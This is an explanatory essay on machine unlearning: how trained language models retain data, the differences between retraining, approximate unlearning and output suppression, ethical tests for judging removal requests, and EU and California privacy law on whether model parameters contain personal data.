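# What counts as a legitimate target for removal from a trained AI model

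## What it means to remove something from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the field of computer science that studies how to make a trained AI model lose something it acquired in training. A removal request is a demand that a trained model no longer contain something, or no longer produce it. Someone might send one after finding that a chatbot gives out their phone number or reproduces an article they own the rights to. The request goes to the model owner, the company or other body that controls the model and can change, retrain or withdraw it. The target of a request may be a set of data, a piece of knowledge or a way of behaving.

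What the owner can do about a target depends on how the target got into the model.

### How training turns data into parameters

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the code that uses them to predict the next word of a text. Training sets the parameters. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with a sentence that breaks off after "she turned". Early in training, the model completes it more or less at random. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats this over millions of sentences, until the model predicts "right" or "around" far more often than a word that makes no sense.

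Each sentence in the training data slightly changes a shared set of numbers, so no sentence has a place of its own and each number is shaped by a great many sentences. OpenAI states that its models therefore keep no copies of their training data. That is a fair description of the file format, but it goes too far as a reassurance, because models also retain a portion of their training data exactly or almost exactly, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. This is usually called memorization, and it means the model can reproduce text nearly word for word, or images nearly exactly.

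A phone number in a database sits in a row, which an operator can delete without changing the neighboring rows. Researchers have looked for something similar in language models, with mixed results. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes facts as stored in a "distributed but partially localizable form". For example, a model's recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris depends heavily on a few components in the middle of its stack of layers. An editing method named ROME exploits this by making a small change to one block of parameters, so that the same prompt retrieves a different answer.

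However, changing an answer is easier than finding everything that supports it. According to *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), several layers must process a fact before the model can use it, and no single layer retrieves it. The paper also cites earlier work in which the best place to edit a fact was often not where standard methods had located it. The form of the question also matters. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), different parameters support the same fact under different tasks.

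Memorized passages are harder still to isolate. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes a memorized paragraph as spread over many triggers and entangled with the model's general language ability. In one experiment in *Memorization Sinks* (2025), researchers tried to keep memorized text separate from that ability from the start by letting repeated passages update only a reserved set of components. The model learned more slowly, and its performance still suffered when they removed those components.

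A wrong answer does not show that a model has lost a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model new facts one after another until it could no longer answer any test question about some of the earlier ones. It then measured the probability the model still assigned to a plain statement of each fact it now got wrong. When the facts had been taught through repeated statements, about 69% of the original increase in probability remained. Most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact.

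### Retraining, approximate unlearning and suppression

Suppose a model has learned the phone number of a woman named Maria Keller. A sports club put the number on its website, two local directories copied the page, and all three pages went into the training data. When a user asks for Keller's number, the model gives it correctly, and Keller writes to the model's owner.

The owner could retrain, which means taking the target out of the data and training a new model from scratch on what is left. Researchers call the three pages the forget set and the remaining data the retain set. Since the new model never processed the three pages, they cannot have shaped its parameters. But the owner loses all the earlier training, and Bogen and colleagues describe the cost as often prohibitive for the largest models. An owner who plans ahead can reduce it. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) explains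 a scheme called SISA, in which the owner splits the training data into portions and trains a separate model on each. Keller's request then means retraining only the models whose portions held her pages. An owner cannot apply SISA to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

Approximate unlearning keeps the existing model and changes its parameters, so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the target. One common technique, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget set. Training made the digits of Keller's number more probable after her name, and the new updates make them less probable. Left to itself, this can quickly ruin the model, so many methods use the retain set as a counterweight. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of the field, give the quantity to minimize as:

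total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retaining loss

The forgetting loss falls as Keller's number becomes less probable. The retaining loss falls as the model does better on the retain set, or stays closer to its old predictions there. The factor λ sets how much the retaining loss counts. For Keller's request, a sensible retain set would include phone numbers the model should still give out, such as the town hall's.

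Suppression stops the model, or the system around it, from producing the target, which may still be present in the parameters. The owner could filter out any reply that contains Keller's number, or add an instruction to the system prompt, the hidden text that the owner places before every conversation. The owner could also train the model to refuse a whole class of questions. OpenAI, for example, states that it trains its models to decline when users ask for real people's addresses or contact information. However, a filter for one number must contain some record of that number, and Liu warns that describing an obscure person's address in a prompt, so that the model will withhold it, risks leaking the address in later replies.

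Approximate unlearning and suppression can look alike because both may consist of further training. They differ in whether the target's influence remains in the parameters, which is hard to establish. Bogen and colleagues class most unlearning methods for generative models as output suppression, since these methods make unwanted output less likely without guaranteeing anything about the data's influence. Ren and colleagues classify methods by their intention and put gradient ascent among those that aim at real removal, but they also discuss recent findings that many such methods may work like suppression in practice. If an owner tells Keller only that it has "unlearned" her number, she doesn't know whether it tried to remove the number's influence or only to make the model less likely to output it.

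### The retrained model as the standard of comparison

Keller would like the model to be as it would have been if her pages had never gone in. A model retrained without them is exactly that, so researchers define unlearning by comparison with retraining. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write *A* for the training algorithm and *D* for the full training data, so training produces the parameters *A*(*D*) and retraining produces *A*(*D* minus the forget set). Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different parameters. Unlearning is therefore exact if the altered model's parameters have the same probability distribution as the retrained model's. Giving the same answers to a finite list of test questions is not enough to meet this definition. Approximate methods allow the two distributions to differ, and the better-founded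 ones come with a mathematical bound on the difference, under stated assumptions.

The comparison also helps identify removal that goes too far. A model that had never been trained on the three pages would presumably treat Keller's name like any other unfamiliar name, without producing gibberish or falling conspicuously silent.

For large language models, though, the retrained model that this standard requires usually does not exist. Owners want unlearning so that they can avoid paying for retraining, and outside auditors cannot retrain the model without the owner's data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore adopts a simpler goal, which is that the model should no longer reproduce what it memorized from the forget set and should preserve everything else.

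Someone must also decide what belongs in the forget set. In Keller's case this is easy once the owner has found the pages. Qiu and colleagues distinguish such requests, which name particular texts, from requests to remove everything about an entity, such as a person or a book. Liu asks how a model should represent Joe Biden once the fact that he was president is removed, and whether the color of his cat must be removed too. Bogen and colleagues find no natural boundary for Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted images may leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while removing comic books, spiders, and the colors red and blue goes far beyond the request. Xu and colleagues note that when the target is a capability, nobody may know which training records produced it.

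### How the aim widened

Bogen and colleagues trace techniques for removing an example from a trained model to work on "decremental learning" more than two decades ago. Cao and Yang later introduced the name "unlearning" in their 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. The paper appeared soon after the European Union's highest court recognized a "right to be forgotten", under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014.

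Cao and Yang wanted systems to forget data for reasons besides privacy. An attacker can weaken a malware detector by slipping doctored samples into its training data, and the detector stays weakened until it forgets them. Ordinary noise in the data also caused problems. A member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he kept getting news about the show even after he deleted the search. Cao and Yang rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depended only on a few sums over the data. To forget a sample, the operator subtracts its share from each sum. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. Bogen and colleagues explain that methods from that era do not carry over easily to generative models.

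The best-known motive for removing something from a trained model then came from European data protection law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Many researchers interpret this right as covering trained models too, though Bogen and colleagues say that interpretation is still very much up for debate.

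Up to this point, the target was normally a set of identifiable records. Generative models made the target harder to tie to particular records, because they could reproduce articles and cartoon characters, answer questions useful to a weapons maker, and repeat falsehoods that did not come from any single document. By 2024, Liu listed copyrighted material, dangerous capabilities and misinformation alongside private data as things people wanted models to unlearn. Liu separates two motives. In "access revocation", someone wants to withdraw data that the model's owner perhaps should never have used, and may need proof that it has gone. In "model correction", the aim is a better model, and good test results may be enough. The technical goal also broadened, and Bogen and colleagues observe that "unlearning" now covers suppressing outputs as well as removing training data.

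### Who makes requests, and how

In 2026, the owners' request pages mainly serve people with a claim over their own data or work. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* is open to anyone, with or without an account, and to legally authorized representatives. The requester fills in a form on the company's Privacy Portal, giving the personal details that appear, links to the chats, detailed reasons, proof of identity and a contact address. The form would suit Keller's request, since the page lists phone numbers among the types of data to specify. OpenAI decides case by case and may refuse. If it agrees, it stops the information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, but it makes no promise on the page about the model's parameters. According to the page, ChatGPT may also search the web, so Keller's number could be coming from the club's live page rather than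 from the model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepts requests to erase or correct personal data and objections to its use. It warns that its ability to find data about a particular person is limited because it does not link training data to individuals. It asks for a name, an email address, and details such as a screenshot of the response, the prompt or the web addresses involved. Under certain privacy laws, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying FAQ, people can object or have inaccurate data in responses corrected. They can do so through the Help Center or the "Report legal issue" option below a response. Meta seems to offer the least. Its form, as quoted by the privacy-software vendor Redact, gives people no way to "access, download, correct or delete" personal information from third parties used for its AI, although Meta reviews requests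 in line with local law.

Rights-holders have separate channels. Anyone who files through OpenAI's *Copyright disputes* form must declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner. OpenAI warns on the form that it may pass the report to whoever posted the content, a process that suits uploaded material better than a model's parameters. *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI required copyright holders to opt out of its video generator Sora character by character and accepted no blanket requests. Families and estates also made requests, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice King objected to them.

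Website owners can also opt out of crawling by OpenAI's GPTBot, which keeps their pages out of future training data but doesn't change existing models. OpenAI's privacy and copyright forms have no option for safety researchers who want hazardous knowledge removed.

### Not in the model, or not in its output

BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT* describes an OpenAI portal that lists "Do not train on my content" and "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses" as options. The first governs what goes into training and the second what users see, so neither is a request to remove anything from a finished model's parameters.

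A method can succeed at one without succeeding at the other. After suppression, Keller's number may still be in the parameters, where an unusual prompt could bring it out. After retraining, the model might still produce the number because it has learned from other entries what phone numbers look like, an example Bogen and colleagues use. They also describe a worse case, in which a user supplies public details about someone whose records the owner has removed, and the retrained model infers that person's health from the records of similar people. Their image example is CommonCanvas, which can still draw Mickey Mouse even though the only pictures of him in its training data were personal photographs.

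Keller and the owner therefore need to agree on what she is asking for before they discuss methods. If she wants a chatbot to stop giving her number to strangers who then call her, a filter may be enough. If she objects to the company using her data at all, a filter doesn't address her complaint, even if no user ever sees the number again.

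## How to judge whether a removal request is legitimate

Once Keller and the owner agree on what she is asking for, someone still has to decide whether she should get it. A private person's phone number is an easy case. It would be harder if Keller were a mayor who wanted a model to lose the record of her expenses, or if a stranger had written in her name. Five questions help to separate good requests from bad ones:

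1. What is the ground, meaning the reason for the removal?
2. Does the requester have standing, meaning an entitlement to make this particular request?
3. Can the requester and the owner specify the target?
4. What do others lose if it goes?
5. Would a milder measure meet the ground?

The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. The ground for a request determines who has standing, since a danger to the public concerns more people than an invasion of one person's privacy. The target must be clear before anyone can estimate what others would lose from its removal. The owner can compare milder measures only after establishing which complaint those measures must address and how much damage full removal would do.

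The questions are based on three views about why a model's owner should remove anything. The first is that particular people can have claims the owner should respect, the second is that removal can prevent serious harm, and the third is that knowledge should stay accessible unless there is a good enough reason to remove it.

### Claims and the duty to forget

On the claims view, the model's owner owes removal to someone with a claim over the material, such as its author or the person it describes. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?* (2026), base the case for forgetting in privacy law on autonomy, dignity and control over one's information. Basu, in *The Importance of Forgetting* (2022), makes the more ambitious argument that people have a moral duty to forget certain things about one another.

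Basu starts from the idea that a belief can wrong the person it is about. If your mother thinks you have wasted your degree, you may feel that she owes you an apology even if she never tells anyone. Basu argues that our identities depend partly on the stories other people believe about us. People change, so those around them have to let go of stories that no longer fit. Holding on to an outdated story can wrong someone because everyone has a fundamental interest in shaping who they are and how they appear to others.

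The first juvenile courts in the United States worked this way, destroying records so that children could start adult life without them. How the information was obtained matters too. American courts exclude evidence that the authorities obtained by violating a defendant's rights, and Basu argues that someone who learns something through a violation of privacy should likewise forget it.

Basu calls the duty prima facie, which means that weightier considerations can defeat it. A whistleblower's leak may violate someone's privacy, but the public's right to know about the misconduct outweighs that. People also can't demand to be forgotten entirely. In Elena Ferrante's novel *My Brilliant Friend*, Lila wants to vanish without a trace, and Basu thinks she goes too far in expecting her best friend to forget that she ever existed.

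Basu's argument is about human memory and search engines, and it only partly carries over to models. A model probably doesn't think badly of anyone in the way a disappointed mother does, so the claim that a belief can wrong someone by itself is hard to apply. The interest in identity applies more easily, because a model can repeat an old story for years to anyone who asks. The duty then falls on the model's owner, who controls whether it keeps repeating the story.

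### Preventing serious harm

Nobody has a personal claim over a method for making a pathogen more contagious, and the people an attack would kill don't know they have a reason to ask a model's owner to remove it. If owners acted only on personal claims, they would ignore dangers this serious. People who hold the harm view therefore justify removal by what someone could do with the model, regardless of who wrote the material or whether the owner acquired it lawfully.

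On the harm view, the case for removal depends on evidence that the model makes a serious harm more likely and that the removal would make it less likely. True information can still qualify for removal, since information hazards, the risks from spreading true information, are among the main concerns. Without a high threshold of seriousness, the harm view would permit removing much of a science curriculum, because a lot of ordinary chemistry would help a poisoner a little.

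### The presumption of access

People who hold the access view argue that users come to a model to learn things, and that anyone who wants to prevent this should have to justify it. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, gives this view a legal form. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds. *Freedom of information, opinion and expression* (Australian Human Rights Commission, 2013) reproduces the article's third paragraph, which requires any restriction to have a basis in law and to be necessary to respect the rights or reputations of others or to protect national security, public order, public health or morals.

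Lawyers usually test a restriction on expression for legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains how strictly to apply these tests. Access is the norm, and restriction must remain the exception. A law must be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it may not give officials unlimited discretion. The government must show the exact nature of the threat and a direct and immediate connection between the threat and the expression. It must also choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

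The treaty binds states, so the test applies directly when a regulator orders a removal. The treaty does not directly bind a company acting on its own policy. The Committee does, however, expect states to protect people from private parties who would impair these freedoms, as far as the freedoms can apply between private parties. The test is still useful to a model's owner, particularly because powerful people could misuse removal to edit the public record.

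A fact removed from a model is still in the library, which reduces the loss, and an owner should take that into account. But the library is less help to people who rely on the model to find things they would not know how to look up.

### From the views to the questions

The aims that Article 19 permits closely match the other two views. Respect for the rights and reputations of others covers most claims, and security, public order and health cover most serious harms. The access view therefore adds a burden of proof for whoever wants the removal. A company may decide that its chatbot should avoid a touchy subject, but a requester who merely finds the subject embarrassing has no grounds to demand that it do so.

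Who may request a removal depends on the reason for it. If the reason is a person's claim over the target, the request should come from that person or an authorized representative. Several people may have a claim over the same target. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) gives the example of genetic data, which also reveals information about relatives who never consented to its use. Suppose one sister wants her genome removed from a medical model and another wants hers to stay in. Each has standing to protect her own interests, but neither can decide for the other. If the reason is a public danger, the requester's identity matters much less. Anyone may point out that a model explains how to culture a pathogen, and the warning should be judged on its evidence.

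A restriction must be precise, so one test of a removal request is whether anyone can specify the target. If Keller asked the owner to remove "everything harmful about me", the owner would have the kind of discretion the Committee warns against. Her description should be clear enough that two people testing the model would agree on which answers have to change. She does not need to identify the training records, which only the owner can search.

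To judge whether a removal is proportionate, the owner must consider what others would lose. Users may lose information they need, and some may lose more than others. Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) warn in *Memory Undone* that erasing the perspectives of people already underrepresented in the data can silence them.

Removing one person's data can also reduce the privacy of others in the training data. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, show that this can happen even if the owner retrains perfectly. Suppose a firm publishes the median of five salaries, in thousands: 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Alice, who earns 70, has her entry deleted, and the firm recomputes the median. If it takes the lower of the two middle values, the median falls from 50 to 40, which is the exact salary of a colleague who didn't request a deletion. The paper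 also proves that, for a specially constructed task, someone who controls a very small number of records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by deleting those records one at a time and watching how the output changes. Nobody has shown this for a large language model. The attack also needs a new output after each deletion, so handling requests in batches would give an attacker less information.

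An owner also can't judge the loss one request at a time. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Cianfarani and Cohen compare independent deletion requests with coordinated ones, such as when a guild of romance authors votes to withdraw all its members' books. They prove that, in a simple learning setting, coordinated requesters can do more damage to a model than independent ones. In their image-classification experiments, deleting the pictures that contributed most to the model's performance reduced that performance clearly more than deleting pictures at random. They assumed that requesters wanted to cause as much damage as possible, so this is a worst case. Each guild member keeps an individual claim, but the owner should add up the losses from all their requests.

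Cianfarani and Cohen also describe Bob, who tests a model before its owner publishes the parameters. The model reveals nothing about him, so he doesn't request deletion. The owner then processes everyone else's deletions, and the altered model outputs Bob's personal information. By then the parameters are public, and he has no remedy.

Only serious losses to other people should count against a valid claim, such as harm to another person's rights or to the public's ability to learn of misconduct. A defender of the claims view might object that other people's losses should not count at all, since a thief has to return a bicycle however much the neighbors enjoyed riding it. This is a good reason not to refuse Keller's request merely because the model works slightly better with her data. But information about one person, unlike a bicycle, is often also information about other people or public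 events.

The final question comes from the requirement of necessity. For example, the Committee says a ban on advertising in one language to protect speakers of another fails this requirement if the government could protect them without restricting expression. In another case, a teacher had published material hostile to a religious community, and the Committee accepted that the state could move the teacher to a non-teaching job to protect children of that faith.

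Regulators and courts have drawn similar distinctions for data. *Machine Unlearning* (Floridi, 2023) contrasts deleting information with blocking access to it. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018, the UK's data protection regulator required the company to delete the data it held. In 2014, when Mario Costeja González objected to search results that linked to newspaper pages about his old debts, the EU's highest court required Google only to stop listing the pages, which stayed online. Hutson and colleagues apply the same principle to unlearning, and argue that the severity of the remedy should match the gravity of the harm or the unlawful use.

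### Three modes of forgetting

A milder measure is adequate only if it resolves the requester's complaint. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) distinguishes three modes of forgetting. These leave different amounts of the target in the model, so they resolve different complaints.

| Mode | What the owner does | Complaint it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Never knowing, or forgetting exactly | Keeps the target out of training, or retrains without it | "You should not have this at all." |
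| Knowing, then forgetting imperfectly | Uses approximate unlearning | "This should stop following me", if the requester can accept some risk that it returns |
| Knowing but not acting on it | Suppresses the output | "Stop telling people this", for as long as the suppression works |

The main disagreement is about whether suppression can ever be enough. Aslam and colleagues compare suppression to a state that has collected detailed records of its citizens' movements and guarantees that officials will never use them. Even a perfect guarantee would not satisfy the citizens, because they object to the state having the records at all. Chang, in *Superintelligent AI and the Right to Be Forgotten*, argues that suppression can be enough. Chang expects superintelligent systems to reconstruct deleted data by inference, and concludes that the law should regulate how AI uses information, whether or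 not the system still holds it. Under Chang's "functional forgetting", a system may retain information as long as the information does not influence its outputs. Basu is closer to Chang, and recognizes "siloing" as one form of forgetting, in which a person walls off a memory so that it plays no part in their reasoning.

The comparison with the state is most persuasive when the owner obtained the information wrongly or the information is very sensitive. It fits a leaked medical file much better than a phone number that a sports club put on its own website. Aslam and colleagues suggest that regulators might accept suppression for some kinds of public information and require near-exact forgetting for sensitive personal data. They also want any owner who chooses a weaker mode to explain publicly why the stronger one would cost too much.

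Chang's standard is also stricter than it may look, because a filter that deletes a sentence from a reply does not stop the information from influencing the rest of the reply. If a bank used the model to rate loan applicants, a rumor that the filter deleted from the reply could still lower someone's rating.

### Whether a high cost cancels the duty

Owners often respond that exact forgetting is too expensive. The ethical principle "ought implies can" holds that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Floridi uses it to limit both legal and ethical demands for removal, and warns that an infeasible demand may amount to a ban. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI responded by temporarily making ChatGPT unavailable in Italy.

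Aslam and colleagues use the same principle to extend what people can demand. You can't expect a friend to forget an embarrassing evening, because people can't erase memories at will. A company can retrain a model, so it doesn't have that excuse. They point to Stability AI, which removed explicit images from its training data and retrained its image generator for version 2.0. It kept the works of artists who had objected, although it could have removed those in the same way.

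Floridi's account of the options supports this reading. Floridi describes retraining as potentially very expensive, but that doesn't make it impossible. An owner can also withdraw a model, though Floridi considers that too drastic in many cases. Taken literally, the principle excuses very little. It does excuse the owner of an open-weight model from removing a target from copies that strangers have already downloaded, but that owner can still change its own service and its later models.

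Cost still matters, but it should count for less when the owner's choices created it. A company that scraped the web without recording where each page came from, and trained a single model on everything, made removal expensive. If expense cancelled the duty to remove data, owners would have less of a duty the more careless they had been. Although people cannot forget at will, Basu thinks we have enough indirect control over what we dwell on and let fade to make us responsible. An owner has much more control before training begins, because it can keep records of its sources and design the model in parts that are easier to retrain.

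Retraining a large model to remove Keller's three pages, however, would also affect people other than the owner. It would use computing power that could have served many of them, and another request might arrive the next day. It is usually better to leave the pages out of the next model, which the owner will train anyway. This is easy once someone has found them. High expense can therefore justify a delay, with suppression or approximate unlearning in the meantime, but it does not by itself end the duty to a person with a valid claim.

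### Dorian and the false allegations

Aslam and colleagues imagine a man named Dorian, whom anonymous forum users falsely accused of fraud. The posts later disappeared from the web, but by then they were in a language model's training data. Because Dorian's name is unusual, the model learned to associate him strongly with fraud. It now repeats the accusations, sometimes in answer to unrelated questions.

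Dorian can base his request on his reputation, which Article 19 expressly protects. He also has an interest in how others see him, and the story was never true of him. Even the access view supports him, because the UN Human Rights Committee states that people should be able to have incorrect personal data about them corrected. The Committee does oppose general bans on mistaken opinions, but Dorian is disputing a factual claim about one named person. The example assumes that the claim is false, but in a real case the owner would have to decide that. Someone in Dorian's position should supply whatever evidence he can, such as the forums' reasons for taking the posts down, and the owner should give little credit to uncorroborated anonymous accusations.

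He clearly has standing, as the accusations are about him. His name is unusual enough for the owner to rule out a namesake. He can specify the target as the association between his name and the alleged fraud. The owner can look for the posts in its data and test the model with questions about his business, character and garden. The owner should not remove everything about him, since the model also correctly describes him as an innovative entrepreneur and a skilled gardener.

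Others would lose almost nothing, because no investor or customer benefits from believing a false accusation. The main risk is that an imprecise method would also remove true facts about Dorian, which would hurt him first.

Milder measures would only partly help. A filter for the exact wording of the posts would miss paraphrases, and the model repeats the accusations more or less explicitly. Blocking every answer that contains his name would also hide his legitimate work. Neither measure would stop the model's association of him with fraud from influencing judgments about him that never mention it. The owner should therefore filter what it can immediately, try approximate unlearning and test the result, and exclude the posts from its next training run. Dorian would probably prefer exact removal at once, but that would mean retraining the entire model, which is hard to justify for one person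 if the interim measures work. Aslam and colleagues also doubt that current approximate methods can give him as much assurance as he expects.

### If the allegation were true

Now suppose that a court convicted Dorian of fraud last year, and the model reports this accurately. Everything else stays the same.

His case for removal becomes much weaker. The UN Human Rights Committee insists that defamation laws include truth as a defense. Basu's argument does not help him much either, because the duty to let go of a story arises when it no longer fits the person, and a year is a short time. Nobody violated his privacy to learn of a conviction in open court. He still has an interest in how others see him, but strangers are no longer lying about him.

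Dorian's standing is the same as before, and he can specify the target just as well, but others would now lose more if it were removed. He runs a business, so people considering whether to lend him money or work with him have a strong reason to know about a recent fraud. The owner should refuse to remove the conviction because that information could protect them.

The model's owner may still owe Dorian something smaller than removal. If someone asks how Dorian grows his roses and the model brings up his conviction, he can fairly object that the conviction is irrelevant. Basu observes that information appropriate in one setting can be inappropriate in another, and that an old newspaper in a library was once effectively forgotten because few people looked for it. The owner could train the model to mention the conviction only when it is relevant, and to give the date and the offense correctly.

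Morally, the owner should also be willing to reconsider the request later. After fifteen honest years, people could infer less about Dorian from the conviction, fewer people would need to know about it, and Basu's reasons for letting go would be much stronger. Data protection statutes have their own exceptions to erasure, so the legal answer may differ.

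## Requests about personal data

In the European Union, Keller can base her request on the right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a phone number next to a full name qualifies. The duty to erase falls on the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to process the data.

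### Article 17 and its exceptions

A controller must erase someone's data without undue delay if at least one of these grounds applies:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
- The person objects to the processing, and the controller has no overriding grounds for it.
- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
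- EU or national law requires the controller to erase the data.
- The controller collected the data while offering an online service to a child.

Owners almost never have consent to use scraped pages. They usually rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that allows processing unless the interests of the people whose data is used outweigh the owner's. Those people can object for reasons related to their own situation, and the owner must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Keller could object that strangers keep calling her, which would support a demand for erasure.

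The right has exceptions. A controller may keep data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, or for legal claims. It may also keep data for archiving, research or statistics if erasure would seriously impair that work. Model owners have most reason to invoke the exception for freedom of expression and information, but it is hard to see how it could cover Keller's number.

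Some organizations handle erasure badly even in ordinary databases. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, reported on a year-long check of erasure practice by 32 authorities. Responses came from 764 controllers, from small businesses to public bodies. The authorities found seven recurring problems, including that some controllers had no proper procedure for requests, some struggled to delete data from backups, and some did not know how to weigh erasure against other rights. Others used poor techniques to anonymize data instead of deleting it. A model's owner makes a similar claim to have anonymized data if it tells Keller that the parameters contain no personal data.

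### What *Google Spain* required

The GDPR built on an earlier EU law, which the EU's highest court interpreted in *Google Spain* (2014), the case about Mario Costeja González and his old debts. The court held that a search engine is a controller in its own right, so he could go to Google without first asking the newspaper. He did not have to prove that the links had harmed him. As a rule, the court held, a person's rights outweigh both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the pages through that person's name, except when the person's role in public life gives others a strong reason to see the information.

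Google had to remove the links only from the results of searches for his name, and could still show the pages to someone who searched for the property auction they announced. In 2019 the court ruled that EU law does not require Google to remove links from versions of its search engine for users outside the EU.

The judgment helps Keller because the court was worried that anyone could type in a name and get a profile of the person. A chatbot can produce such a profile too, so she can argue that it should stop giving out her number when people ask about her. But the court did not tell Google to delete everything it held about Costeja González, so the judgment gives little guidance on whether an owner must also change a model's parameters.

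### Whether parameters contain personal data

If a model's parameters contain no personal data, Keller's right covers the training data and the chatbot's replies, but not the model itself. If they do contain personal data, filtering the replies may not be enough, and a company that buys or licenses the model takes on the same duties as if it had acquired a database of personal information.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the first position in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024). Its argument starts from how models process text. A model first breaks text into fragments called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the mathematical relationships between tokens, so the model learns, for example, that "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort.

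The authority contrasts these relationships with things the EU's highest court has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those refers to a particular person or something belonging to them. A fragment like "ller" does not refer to anyone in particular, and in the authority's view, the probability that it comes next doesn't either. Denmark's authority reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

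Researchers can sometimes extract training data from models, but the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) doubts that this proves the models store personal data. A model's output may match the training data by coincidence, and researchers can't rule that out without the training data, which owners rarely publish. Under EU case law, a way of identifying someone doesn't make data personal if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort, and the authority thinks extraction attacks may meet both conditions.

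The argument's weakness is that it would also imply that a filing card holds no personal data. A card that reads "Mia Müller lied" consists of letters, and no single letter relates to her. What matters is whether someone can recover the statement from the way its parts are arranged, and because models memorize some of their training data, people sometimes can. Keller's callers don't need an attack, since they only have to ask. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, argues that the prompt is itself the means of identification, so the question for each application is how likely someone is to enter that prompt. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), also disagrees with Hamburg's emphasis and warns that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

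But Hamburg is right that training on a page does not guarantee that the model retains it. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that an owner has to examine the model itself to find out what it has retained.

### The EDPB's case-by-case test

The Irish authority asked the EDPB to settle the question, and the EDPB answered in December 2024 with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The EDPB holds that a model's parameters may have "absorbed" personal data, even if they represent it only as mathematical objects. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. For other models, authorities must decide case by case.

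A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. This must hold for every one of those people, taking into account all the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model trained on data about ten million people is therefore not anonymous if it readily gives out Keller's number, however well it protects everyone else.

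The result also depends on who can access the model. A company may need less testing for a model that only its employees can use than for one open to the public. The owner has to document its tests and may have breached its duty to demonstrate compliance if the documents do not convince an authority.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) weaken Hamburg's argument about effort. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody is motivated to identify people, counts illegal methods if there is good evidence that someone may use them, and expects AI agents to make identification cheaper. However, it partly accepts the point about coincidence. In one example, an attacker infers salaries for a whole workforce and has significant confidence that one is right, but can only guess which. The EDPB does not count that as identification. By the same reasoning, a model that invents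 a phone number for everyone has not leaked Keller's if it happens to get hers right.

The EDPB's test fits the technical evidence better than a single answer for all models, because models differ in how much they memorize. It also gives owners a reason to reduce memorization. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the owner broke the law when training it.

### California's different answer

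California's Assembly Bill 1008 amended the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. The bill took effect on January 1, 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. Under the amended law, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

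This differs from Hamburg's position, but perhaps less than it seems. An earlier version, in an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, named "the model weights of artificial neural networks", meaning the parameters. The final text refers instead to systems, which include the filters and interface around a model. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, also cites a legislative analysis of how a company could comply with a deletion request. The company could filter inputs and outputs, leave the person out of the training data, fine-tune the model, or alter its parameters directly. If a filter is enough, the law may not require removing anything from the parameters.

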